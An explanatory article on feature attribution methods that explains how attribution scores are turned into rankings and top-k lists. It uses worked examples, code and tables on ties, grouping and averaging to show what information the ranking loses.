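# Saliency scores and rankings: converting one into the other, and what is lost

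## What a score says and what a ranking says

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by splitting the input into elements and estimating how much each one affected the output. The elements are usually the words of a text, the pixels of an image, or the table columns of a database record. A doctor might want to know which part of a scan led a model to its diagnosis, and developers use attributions to find out why a model fails. The terminology has never been standardized. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists seven names for the image version alone, including sensitivity map, saliency map and feature relevance.

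Some explanations give each element an attribution score, a number for how much the element affected the output and in which direction. Others give a ranking, which lists the elements in order of importance without scores. An element's position in the ranking is its rank, and rank 1 is the most important. Sorting the scores produces a ranking, but the ranking alone is not enough to recover the scores, because many different sets of scores share the same order.

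Take a sentiment model, which reads a text and returns a higher number the more favourable the text is. (The number is not a probability and can exceed 1.) With no words to read, the model returns 0.20. For the phrase "truly superb yet funny" it returns 0.90. Two explanations, S and T, divide the rise of 0.70 among the four words:

| Word | Score in S | Score in T | Rank in both |
|---|---|---|---|
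| truly | 0.05 | 0.20 | 3 |
| superb | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| yet | −0.03 | −0.25 | 4 |
| funny | 0.08 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Sum | 0.70 | 0.70 | |

Ranked from highest score to lowest, both explanations give the order superb, funny, truly, yet. But if the same method produced both, they describe different models. Under S, the model responds almost entirely to "superb". Under T, "funny" matters nearly as much as "superb", and "yet" lowers the output by 0.25. If each word acts independently, so that deleting it subtracts exactly its score from the output, then deleting "funny" lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.82 for the model behind S, and to 0.55 for the model behind T. A reader who has only the ranking cannot tell which of the two models it describes.

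### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to get a score is occlusion, which means removing an element or covering it with something neutral, running the model again, and recording the change in the output. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the technique to Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a fixed patch across an image and recorded how the prediction changed at each position. The score has the same unit as the output, so if a model returns a probability, the score is a difference in probability.

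In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it). This score has no unit, and it is negative when the model does better without the word. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film flat "but with a revelatory performance", because the word suggested a positive one.

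Gradient methods measure how fast the output would change if an element's value changed slightly, without altering the input itself. One backward pass through a neural network computes this for every element. The unit is output per unit of input, such as class score per step of pixel brightness. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Their stated aim was to "rank the pixels" by influence. They kept only the absolute value of each gradient, so their maps show how strongly a pixel affects the class score but not in which direction.

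A gradient measures the rate of change at one point, not how much an input contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one variable. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, and so is the score, although the variable produced the entire output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by starting from a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance between them. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the distance and 0 for the rest. The average is therefore one half, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, again in the units of the output.

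Shapley values come from game theory, where Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts with no elements and adds them one at a time. The change in output when an element is added is its marginal gain. This gain depends on which elements are already there ("funny" may add less once "superb" is in place), so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. The four-word phrase has 24 orders. In a phrase of n words, a word's marginal gain when added to a particular set of s words has the weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the model's average output when none of the elements are given. Their scores add up to the difference between that average and the actual output, and are in the same unit as the output. The number of sets doubles with each new element,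 and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 elements. Beyond that, practitioners estimate the average from a sample.

### Completeness

The scores in S and the scores in T each add up to 0.70, which is the difference between the model's output for the phrase and its output for no words. Both sets therefore satisfy completeness, which means that the scores of all the elements sum to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline. Other names for completeness include efficiency in game theory and local accuracy in the work of Lundberg and Lee.

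Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have completeness. According to Sarpong and Commey's comparison, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation have it too. Both methods pass the output back through a network layer by layer, dividing it up as they go. Plain gradients and occlusion lack completeness. Some practitioners multiply each gradient by the element's value, but those products are complete only if the model is linear.

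Occlusion scores can add up to more or less than the output they are meant to explain. For example, a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, outputs 1. If the baseline for each input is 0, removing either one reduces the output to 0, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to 2. If the model instead returns the larger of the two inputs, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both scores are 0. Shapley values give each input one half in both cases, which adds up to the output of 1.

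Completeness matters most to people who use the output as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums rather than one that picks the most likely label. A customer can ask how much of the premium comes from each item in their credit record, and complete scores give each item's share in money. Similarly, "superb" accounts for 86% of the rise under S and 57% under T. Such percentages need care when some scores are negative. In T, the three positive words add up to 0.95, or 136% of the rise, and "yet" subtracts 0.25.

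Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how it is divided, so two complete methods can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values split the credit equally, so the inputs tie. Both sets of scores sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

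The choice of baseline can also change how credit is divided between the inputs. For the model that multiplies two inputs of 1, Sarpong and Commey calculate Integrated Gradients scores of one half each from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). Both results are correct, since each accounts for the change from a different baseline.

Theorists have tried to narrow the choice of method by adding further conditions. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods which explain an output as a sum of per-element effects, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two other requirements: an absent element must score zero, and an element's score must not fall when the model changes in a way that leaves all its marginal gains the same or larger. Using Shapley values still requires deciding what it means for an element to be absent. Integrated Gradients also has uniqueness results,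 but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other work had produced counterexamples to the original claims. They offer four new sets of conditions that single the method out within a class of attribution methods. A score therefore has a precise meaning only when its method and baseline are specified.

### Scores, rankings and top-k lists

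A third form, the top-k list, contains the k highest-ranked elements, with or without their order. For the example phrase, the top-2 list is "superb" and "funny". Simonyan and colleagues used something similar to locate objects in photographs. They took the pixels with the top 5% of saliency values as samples of the object's colours and ignored how far above the cut-off each pixel was.

This three-way division is older than most attribution methods and comes from research on feature selection, the task of deciding which measured variables to keep when building a model. A biologist with readings for thousands of genes from a few dozen patients wants a short list to test in the laboratory, and wants to know whether a different sample of patients would have produced a different list. Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2006), in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, set out to measure this.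 Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, credit a 2005 version of that study as the first published work on the question. Feature selection rates variables over a whole dataset, whereas attribution rates the elements of one input, but both give answers in the same three forms.

Kalousis and colleagues had to decide which kind of output they were comparing before they could measure stability. An algorithm may return a weighting (a real number for each of m features), a ranking (a position from 1 to m for each), or a subset (a 1 for each feature it keeps and a 0 for each it drops). Kalousis and colleagues call the ranking a simplification of the weighting, and point out that any weighting yields a ranking and any ranking yields a subset, once someone chooses a threshold or a number of features. These conversions cannot be reversed, as Nogueira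 and colleagues say explicitly, and as He and Yu (2018) also say in *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery*. He and Yu give this as the reason most stability measures work on subsets, the one form that every algorithm can supply.

Each form needs its own measure of agreement. Kalousis and colleagues used Pearson's correlation for weightings, Spearman's rank correlation for rankings, and a measure of overlap between the ten best features for subsets. On all three measures, 1 means perfect agreement. Whether a selection method counts as stable can depend on which form of its output is measured. On a colon cancer dataset with 2,000 features and 62 tissue samples, agreement for a common method called information gain was 0.76 for weightings, 0.11 for rankings and 0.49 for subsets.

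Kalousis and colleagues argue that ranks are more directly useful than weightings for choosing a final set of features, although weightings contain the most detail. They also point out that different methods produce weights on different scales, so stability figures based on weights can't be compared across methods, while those based on ranks can. These are good arguments for someone who has to pick ten genes, but they matter less to someone who wants to know what a model did with one input, because that person may not need to select any features.

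### Which comparisons each form permits

Measurement theory distinguishes these forms by type of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. For example, finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, the gaps also have meaning, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, zero means none at all, so it makes sense to call one value twice another.

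A ranking is ordinal, so it shows that "superb" was more important than "funny" but not by how much. Occlusion scores, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients support ratios, because zero has a definite meaning for each of them. It means no change on removal for occlusion, an average marginal gain of zero for Shapley values, and no net change along the path for Integrated Gradients. "Superb" was therefore 7.5 times as important as "funny" under S and 1.14 times as important under T. These ratios apply only to this output and this baseline, and they change if the analyst explains the logarithm of the output instead.

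The zero is easy to lose by accident. Heatmap software often rescales scores to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling S this way gives "yet" 0, "truly" 0.13, "funny" 0.17 and "superb" 1. The gap between "superb" and "funny" is still about 17 times the gap between "funny" and "truly", so the scores remain valid on an interval scale. But "superb" now falsely appears 5.7 times as important as "funny", and "yet" appears to have had no effect, although it lowered the output.

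Plain gradients have a meaningful zero, so one pixel can be twice as influential as another for a small change in brightness. In a table, though, the columns come in different units, and a gradient per year of age can't be directly compared with a gradient per dollar of income. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies the income score by a thousand, which can change the ranking as well as the ratios. Kalousis and colleagues say that the coefficients of a linear classifier, similarly, reflect importance only if all the features are on the same scale.

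The contrast between S and T also appears in real results. Li and colleagues trained three networks to predict the sentiment of film reviews and listed the ten most important words for each, with their ranks and scores. In the most accurate network, "masterpiece" came first with 104 and "sweetest" second with 47. In the least accurate network, "pathetic" came first with 8.3 and "dreadful" second with 6.2. In the third, "masterpiece" and "dreadful" took the top two places, both with a score of 32 to the nearest whole number. The ranks alone would not show that the top word scored more than twice as high as the second in the most accurate network but about the same in the third.

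## Turning scores into a ranking

### Signed or absolute scores

The rankings of S and T ran from the highest signed score to the lowest. An analyst can also ignore the sign and sort by absolute value. S keeps the same order, but in T "yet" (−0.25) moves above "truly" (0.20), so the order becomes superb, funny, yet, truly.

In a signed ranking, the element that lowered the output most comes last, and elements with no effect come somewhere in the middle. A reader who assumes the bottom of the list is unimportant will misread T. An absolute ranking puts elements with no effect last, so it is suited to finding which elements the model used at all, but it mixes elements that raised the output with elements that lowered it. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025) uses an absolute ranking, defining a feature's rank as the number of features with a larger absolute importance.

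Signed sorting suits the question of which elements pushed the output up. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) uses it in a test that replaces elements one at a time and tracks the output, starting with the replacements expected to lower the output most and ending with those expected to raise it most. If the words in T act independently, deleting them in signed order lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.15 and −0.05, until the last deletion, "yet", raises it to 0.20. In absolute order, "yet" is deleted third, which raises the output from 0.15 to 0.40.

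Some researchers drop the negative scores. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes how Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does) using only the features with positive scores. Under that rule, T ranks three words and omits "yet".

A method can get the absolute order roughly right and the signed order wrong, or the reverse. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested both orders on 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They raised each feature's activation and recorded how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. They then compared these effects with attribution scores for a linear classifier trained on the features. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-based scores) had a Spearman correlation with the effects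 of 0.26 in absolute order and −0.05 in signed order. For the classifier's own weights, the correlations were 0.10 in absolute order and 0.41 in signed order. Anyone who sorts by absolute value can easily keep the direction by printing a plus or minus beside each element.

### Grouping elements

Models often work with smaller elements than the ones people want to rank. Language models split many words into subwords, and image models work with pixels even when the reader wants to know about regions. The analyst has to combine the scores of these smaller elements before sorting, because ranks cannot be added up in the same way.

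Suppose a model splits "unforgettable" into three subwords and "heartwarming" into two, and keeps "great" whole:

| Word | Subword scores | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unforgettable | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| heartwarming | 0.28, −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| great | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each rule for combining subword scores puts a different word first. Summing puts "unforgettable" first and "great" last, and averaging reverses that order. Taking the maximum puts "heartwarming" first because it contains the highest-scoring subword.

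Summing is best justified when the scores are complete, because the word scores still add up to the same total. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums SHAP values over subwords for this reason. *ABLE* (2026) extends the idea to models that split the same text differently. It spreads each token's score evenly over the token's characters, then adds up the scores of the characters in each word. Any score that falls on a space goes to the word before it, so no score is lost.

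Summing can favour large groups, so a big patch of sky may outrank a small face simply because it has more pixels. Averaging removes this advantage, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to score sentences. But averaging can also give a low score to a group that has a few strong elements among many weak ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) gives an extreme case from a related task, finding the training documents behind a model's behaviour. When each document's score was the average over all its tokens, recall (the share of the right documents that the ranking found) was 0.01. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall to 0.30, and also changing the loss function behind the scores raised it to 1.00.

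The maximum depends on only one subword. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses it to compare methods that split words differently. The choice between sum and maximum sometimes matters little. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) grouped a prompt's tokens by worked example and found the same overall trend with both.

If the analyst wants absolute values, it is safest to take them after grouping, because taking them earlier stops opposite scores within a group from cancelling. This problem can arise even within a single word, because neural networks represent a word as a list of numbers (an embedding) and some gradient methods score each number separately. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares combining these scores by their mean, which keeps the sign, with combining them by their L2 norm (the square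 root of the sum of squares), which is never negative. If one word has the scores 0.3 and −0.3 and another has 0.1 and 0.1, the second ranks higher by mean (0.1 versus 0), but the first ranks higher by L2 norm (0.42 versus 0.14).

### Argsort and ranks

The argsort operation returns the indices of a list's entries in sorted order. Python counts from zero, so "truly" has index 0, "superb" 1, "yet" 2 and "funny" 3. With NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, the code for S is:

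```python
import numpy as np

words  = np.array(["truly", "superb", "yet", "funny"])
scores = np.array([0.05, 0.60, -0.03, 0.08])

order = np.argsort(-scores, stable=True)   # [1, 3, 0, 2]
ranks = np.argsort(order)                  # [2, 0, 3, 1]
```

The minus sign puts the highest score first, because argsort sorts from lowest to highest. The list `order` gives the word at each position, starting with word 1 ("superb"), then word 3 ("funny"), word 0 ("truly") and word 2 ("yet"). The list `ranks` gives the position of each word, with "truly" in position 2, "superb" in position 0, "yet" in position 3 and "funny" in position 1. Adding 1 to each entry in `ranks` gives the ranks in the table for S and T. The two lists are inverse permutations, so applying argsort to `order` produces `ranks`.

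Both lists contain the numbers 0 to 3 once each, so confusing them raises no error. Reading `order` as the ranks puts "yet" first and "superb" last, reversing the true ranking for S. The opposite mistake, printing `words[ranks]` instead of `words[order]`, gives the same reversed list. Checking a small example can miss the bug because some permutations are their own inverse. This is true of 10 of the 24 possible orders of four elements, including already sorted input, but of fewer than 0.3% of the possible orders of ten.

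Missing scores cause a different error. NumPy stores the result of dividing zero by zero as NaN, "not a number", and sorts it to the end. Many programmers get a descending order by sorting upwards and reversing the result, which moves every NaN to the top of the ranking. Negating the scores before sorting avoids this, as does the `descending=True` option that NumPy (2026) added in version 2.5.0.

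Papers also number ranks differently. In S, "funny" has the second-highest score. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection* (Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell, 2024) gives the most important feature rank 1, so "funny" would get rank 2. Chen and colleagues start at 0, so it would get rank 1. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) defines a word's rank as the number of scores less than or equal to its own, so the most important of four words gets rank 4 and "funny" gets rank 3.

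### Ties

When two scores are equal, NumPy's default sort does not guarantee which comes first. A stable sort, which `stable=True` selects, keeps tied elements in their input order. The result is reproducible but still arbitrary, since the earlier word wins only because it is earlier. SciPy, a companion library, offers five rules for assigning ranks to ties. Its ranks also start from the lowest value, so the analyst again has to negate the scores. For four elements that score 3, 2, 2 and 0, the rules give:

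| Score | Average | Minimum | Maximum | Dense | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Average ranks have the same total as ranks without ties (here 10) and are the usual choice for Spearman's correlation. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) uses them to compare feature rankings from different explanation methods. Minimum ranks are easy to read because they work like sports results, with two elements in joint second place and none in third. Dense ranks leave no gaps, so the last rank is the number of distinct scores. Ordinal ranks break every tie by input order, which is convenient for a test that must delete elements one by one. Random tie-breaking is better for such tests because the analyst can repeat them and see whether the result depends on the tie order. The data-table library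 Polars offers random tie-breaking with a seed that makes each draw repeatable.

A tie can also be the correct result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers correlated features that play symmetric roles in the data. Individual trained models may favour one or the other, but the expected scores are equal, and any rule that breaks the tie disagrees with half of the models. (Noise can also leave scores too close to order reliably.)

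Rounding errors can break a true tie. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a word whose two subwords score 0.1 and 0.2 can outrank an unsplit word that scores 0.3. Rounding the scores to a sensible number of digits before sorting prevents this.

The largest ties occur in sparse explanations, which give most elements a score of exactly zero. One of the classifiers that Xie and Al-Moubayed trained had 32,768 input features and about 1,400 nonzero weights. A stable sort of the absolute weights would leave the other 31,000 or so features in input order, so about 96% of the ranking would depend only on how the features were numbered.

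This can make unrelated explanations look almost identical. Suppose one explanation of a 100-word text gives all the credit to the first word, and another gives it all to the second. With a stable sort, the rankings differ only in their first two places, and Spearman's correlation is 0.99999. With average ranks, it is −0.01. Average ranks don't completely solve the problem, because if both explanations score the same two words in opposite order, the 98 shared zeros still push the correlation close to 1. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore left out the zero-weighted features before calculating agreement.

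The same difficulty arises in images when every pixel in a region shares one score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that a test that reveals pixels one at a time can give very different results depending on whether it goes row by row or in random order. Its modified test grows or shrinks whole groups instead.

### Summaries over many inputs

To rank features over a whole dataset, the analyst can average the scores and then rank, or rank within each input and then average the ranks. The two procedures can disagree. Suppose feature A scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on three inputs, and feature B scores 0.2 on each:

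| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.33 |

Feature A has the higher mean score because of one large effect, but B has the better mean rank because it ranks above A on two of the three inputs. Averaging scores suits someone who cares about the total effect on the output, such as an insurer adding up premiums, while averaging ranks suits someone who wants to know which feature usually matters more.

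Averaging scores is the common practice. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) gives the standard formula for a global SHAP value, which is the mean of the absolute scores over all inputs. Taking absolute values first keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling. A feature that scores 0.5 on half of the inputs and −0.5 on the rest has a mean score of 0 but a mean absolute score of 0.5. Absolute values also discard direction, and *φ-Table* (2025) observes that the usual global report ranks features by magnitude without summarizing direction or uncertainty.

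Averages can also misrepresent individual inputs. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off internal features one at a time and compared the effects with that sentence's SHAP scores and with average scores over many sentences. Among features active in the sentence, the sentence's own scores had a mean correlation of 0.144 with the signed effects for the linear classifier, while the averages had −0.311. For absolute effects, the averages did no worse, at 0.285 against 0.202 for the sentence's own scores.

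Averaging ranks is useful when the scores come from different models with different scales. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) combines ranks from three models. Within each model, it ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value and gives tied features their average rank. It then takes each feature's median rank across the models and breaks any remaining ties by mean normalized importance. Chen and colleagues average ranks over many small random samples of a dataset's rows and columns. These ranks are comparable because each sample has the same number of columns. Ranks of words in texts of different lengths are not comparable, because third place out of 5 is not the same as third place out of 50.

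Another weakness of mean ranks is that the order of two features can depend on which other features are in the list. If we add features C and D to the example, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 on the first input and 0 on the other two, B falls to fourth place on the first input and its mean rank rises from 1.33 to 2. A now ranks first with a mean rank of 1.67, although no score of A or B has changed. B still has the better median rank (1 against 2), and the mean scores of A and B stay the same.

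### Cutting to a top-k list

As an optional last step, the analyst can shorten the ranking. The ranking alone is enough to keep the elements ranked 1 to k, or a fixed percentage of all elements, but the analyst needs the scores to keep every element above a score threshold.

S and T have the same top-2 list, but a threshold of 0.10 gives them different lists. It keeps only "superb" in S, but "superb", "funny" and "truly" in T, plus "yet" if it applies to absolute values. A threshold can also be relative. Keeping the fewest words that make up at least 75% of the total absolute score leaves one word in S and three in T. The length of a threshold list therefore partly reflects how concentrated the scores are, whereas a top-2 list always has two words, however weak the second one is.

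Even with a fixed k, ties can change how many elements are kept. If the scores are 3, 2, 2 and 0 and k is 2, keeping every element ranked 2 or less returns one element with average or maximum ranks, two with ordinal ranks, and three with minimum or dense ranks. The analyst should also say whether the order within the list matters. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell use the term "partial ranked list" for a list that keeps its order, and treat the elements of an unordered list as equally important.

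Any choice of k is somewhat arbitrary. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes proposals to average evaluation results over many cut-offs instead of picking one. Chen and colleagues object to scoring every feature, sorting them all and cutting the list at k, because this uses data and computing time on features that have no chance of reaching the top k. Their method, RAMPART, ranks all the features roughly, discards the lower half and repeats with the rest, so that the finest comparisons are between the strongest candidates. Their proof that it finds the correct top k assumes no ties among those k.

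### What to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers the model output, the baseline, the grouping of elements, any transformation of the scores, and the random seeds, but not the treatment of ties. Reproducing a ranking requires these details:

- the attribution method, the baseline and the model output that the scores explain
- whether the sort used signed, absolute or only positive scores, and whether absolute values came before or after grouping and averaging
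- what counts as one element, and whether group scores are sums, averages or maxima
- any rounding, and what happened to missing scores
- whether ranks start at 0 or 1, and which end is most important
- the tie rule, with the seed if it is random, and the number of elements that scored exactly zero
- for a summary over many inputs, whether the averaging came before or after the ranking, and whether it used means or medians
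- the value of k or the threshold, the treatment of ties at the cut, and whether the order within the list counts
- the software version, and the original scores if there is room to publish them

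## What the ranking no longer contains

Publishing the original scores matters because infinitely many sets of scores share each ranking, and nobody can tell afterwards which set it came from.

### Why no rule can undo the sort

An increasing transformation of the scores, such as doubling them all or adding 0.3 to each, keeps larger scores larger and equal scores equal. If "superb" scores higher than "funny" before the change, it still does afterwards. Sorting uses only these comparisons, so the ranking stays the same.

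Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) prove this as a lemma in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* and use it to interpret an experiment on hate-speech classifiers. Integrated Gradients and SHAP ranked three classifiers in the same order of plausibility (how well the word scores match the words that human annotators marked) but gave different values. Talukdar and colleagues suggest that both methods' scores might be increasing transformations of one underlying importance, though they concede that nothing guarantees it. Their results are evidence against this. Their main plausibility measure depends only on the order of the words in a post, so two methods that order the words alike would get the same value on the same posts, but the values for the main model were 0.59 and 0.52. Part of the difference may come from the sample, since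 they scored about 11,000 posts with Integrated Gradients and only 1,000 with SHAP.

The converse of the lemma also holds. If two sets of scores have the same ranking, some increasing transformation turns one into the other. For S and T, plotting each word's score in T against its score in S gives the points (−0.03, −0.25), (0.05, 0.20), (0.08, 0.35) and (0.60, 0.40). Connecting them from left to right gives a line that always rises, which is an increasing transformation from S to T. A ranking therefore preserves only which of two scores is larger, or whether they tie.

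Many sets of scores share the same ranking. The n scores can be treated as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, where the points at which two particular scores tie form a flat boundary. *The Hopf Monoid of Orbit Polytopes* (2019) describes how these boundaries cut the space into cones, one for each order without ties. All points in a cone therefore share a ranking. There are n! cones, as *Geometrically constructed bases for homology of partition lattices* notes, because any of the n elements can come first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on. Four words have 24 possible rankings without ties, and 75 when rankings with ties, which lie on the boundaries, are included.

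Each cone is full-dimensional, so every score can move a little in either direction, independently of the others, without changing the order. The smallest gap in S is 0.03, between "funny" and "truly", so changing each of the four scores by less than 0.015 preserves the ranking. Some larger changes also preserve it, such as multiplying S by any positive number or averaging it with T. The ranking narrows the possible scores to one of 24 cones but doesn't determine any of the four numbers.

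*Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) describes the same fact in terms of calculus. As the scores change, the ranks stay constant inside a cone and jump at its boundaries, so their derivatives are either zero or undefined. A training procedure that follows derivatives therefore can't use ranks to adjust the scores, and Blondel and colleagues built a smooth substitute for ranking. Order-only tests, which give the same result for any two sets of scores with the same ranking, are similarly limited. Zhou and Shah point out that, if no scores tie, such a test can produce at most n! different results for an input of n elements, which is 24 for the four-word phrase.

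A rule can turn a ranking into scores, but it cannot always recover the original ones. For example, a rule could give "superb" 4, "funny" 3, "truly" 2 and "yet" 1. Sorting those numbers returns the ranking. But S and T have the same ranking and different scores, so any rule must give both the same four numbers, which will be wrong for at least one of them. "Funny" scores 0.08 in S and 0.35 in T, so any single number assigned to it will be off by at least 0.135 in one of the two cases.

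### An inventory of the losses

The following properties of the scores can all change while the ranking stays the same:

| Property | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "yet" | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Gap between "superb" and "funny" | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Gap between "funny" and "truly" | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gap between "truly" and "yet" | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| "Superb" divided by "funny" | 7.5 | 1.14 |
| Share of "superb" in the total | 86% | 57% |

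**Zero and signs.** A ranking has no zero point, so a reader can't tell whether the last word lowered the output or just raised it the least. "Yet" lowered the output in both S and T, but the ranking would be the same if the scores were 0.45 for "superb", 0.13 for "funny", 0.10 for "truly" and 0.02 for "yet", which also add up to 0.70 but are all positive.

A ranking doesn't record the gaps between scores, so it can't be used to cut a list at its widest gap. The largest gap comes after "superb" in S and after "truly" in T, so cutting there would keep one word from S and three from T.

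A ranking doesn't preserve the ratios between scores, so an analyst can't compare those ratios with the model's behaviour. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) observes that different scores can give the same pixel order. It prefers scores proportional to effects, so that perturbing pixels with twice the total score changes the output twice as much.

A ranking omits the **total** of the scores. If every score in S were divided by 100, "superb" would still come first, but the four words together would raise the output by only 0.007, from 0.200 to 0.207. Every ranking has a first place, even when the model barely responds to the input. If a method has completeness, a reader can check its scores for errors by comparing their sum with the change in output, but cannot do this with ranks alone.

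**Concentration.** The share of "superb" in the table is one measure of concentration. Another, which also works when some scores are negative, is to add up the absolute scores, square the total and divide by the sum of the squared scores. The result is 1 if one word has all the credit and 4 if four words share it equally. It is 1.6 for S and 3.7 for T, so the model behind S behaves almost as if it used only one word, while the model behind T uses all four.

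**Comparability between inputs.** Suppose S and T explain two different reviews, and a developer wants one list of the words that raised the output most. With the scores, the list starts with "superb" from S, followed by "superb", "funny" and "truly" from T, and then "funny" from S. The second-ranked word in one review may therefore matter less than the third-ranked word in another. With only the rankings, the developer could merge the lists in 70 ways without breaking either order, and would have no basis for choosing one.

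### What a known total adds

Some of these losses are smaller if the reader knows a little more than the order. For example, many tools convert scores to shares that are never negative and add up to 1. If the shares in ranked order are p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ, their average is 1/n, so the largest share, p₁, is at least 1/n. It is at most 1 because the others cannot be negative.

For a lower position k, the k highest shares are all at least as large as pₖ, and together they add up to at most 1. So k × pₖ is at most 1, and pₖ lies between 0 and 1/k. It can be 0 because the top element may have everything, and it can be 1/k because the first k elements may share everything equally. (Both extremes need ties. Without ties, the shares can come as close to them as one likes.)

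*Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods*, which compares ways of turning ranks into weights, describes the possible shares as a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in more dimensions. For four elements its corners are (1, 0, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the bounds above are the highest and lowest values at these corners. For S and T, an analyst can get non-negative shares by dividing each absolute score by the sum of the absolute scores:

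| Rank by absolute score | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share | Share in S | Share in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 79% | 33% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 11% | 29% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% | 7% | 21% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 4% | 17% |

The bounds are too wide to tell S from T. They are more informative about the bottom of a long list. In a ranking of 196 elements, the one in 100th place has at most 1% of the total, but the elements from 100th place down could together have up to 49%, so dismissing them as a group would be a mistake.

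Publishing the top word's share alongside the ranking is enough to distinguish the two explanations, and it considerably narrows the possible shares of the other words. In S, "superb" has 79%, which leaves 21% for the other three words. The second word has at least a third of that remainder and at most all of it, so its share is between 7% and 21%. In T, "superb" has 33%, which leaves 67%. The second word has at least a third of that remainder but no more than "superb" itself, so its share is between 22% and 33%.

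Knowing the total helps much less when scores can be negative. The top score is still at least the average, but the upper bounds no longer hold, because negative scores can offset positive ones of any size.

### Counting bits

Storage gives a rough measure of how much a ranking leaves out. An image model may divide a picture into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The patches have 196! possible rankings without ties, and identifying one takes log₂(196!), or about 1,215 bits. Storing the patches' 196 scores as 32-bit numbers takes 6,272 bits, about five times as many.

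The figure of 5,057 bits does not measure how much information about the model sorting destroys. The size of a file is only an upper bound on the information in it, reached only if every possible content is equally likely. Attribution scores contain well below that much information about the model, because neighbouring patches often have similar scores and, if the scores are Shapley values estimated from a sample, their last digits are mostly noise. The figure for the ranking is also an upper bound, since some orders are more likely than others.

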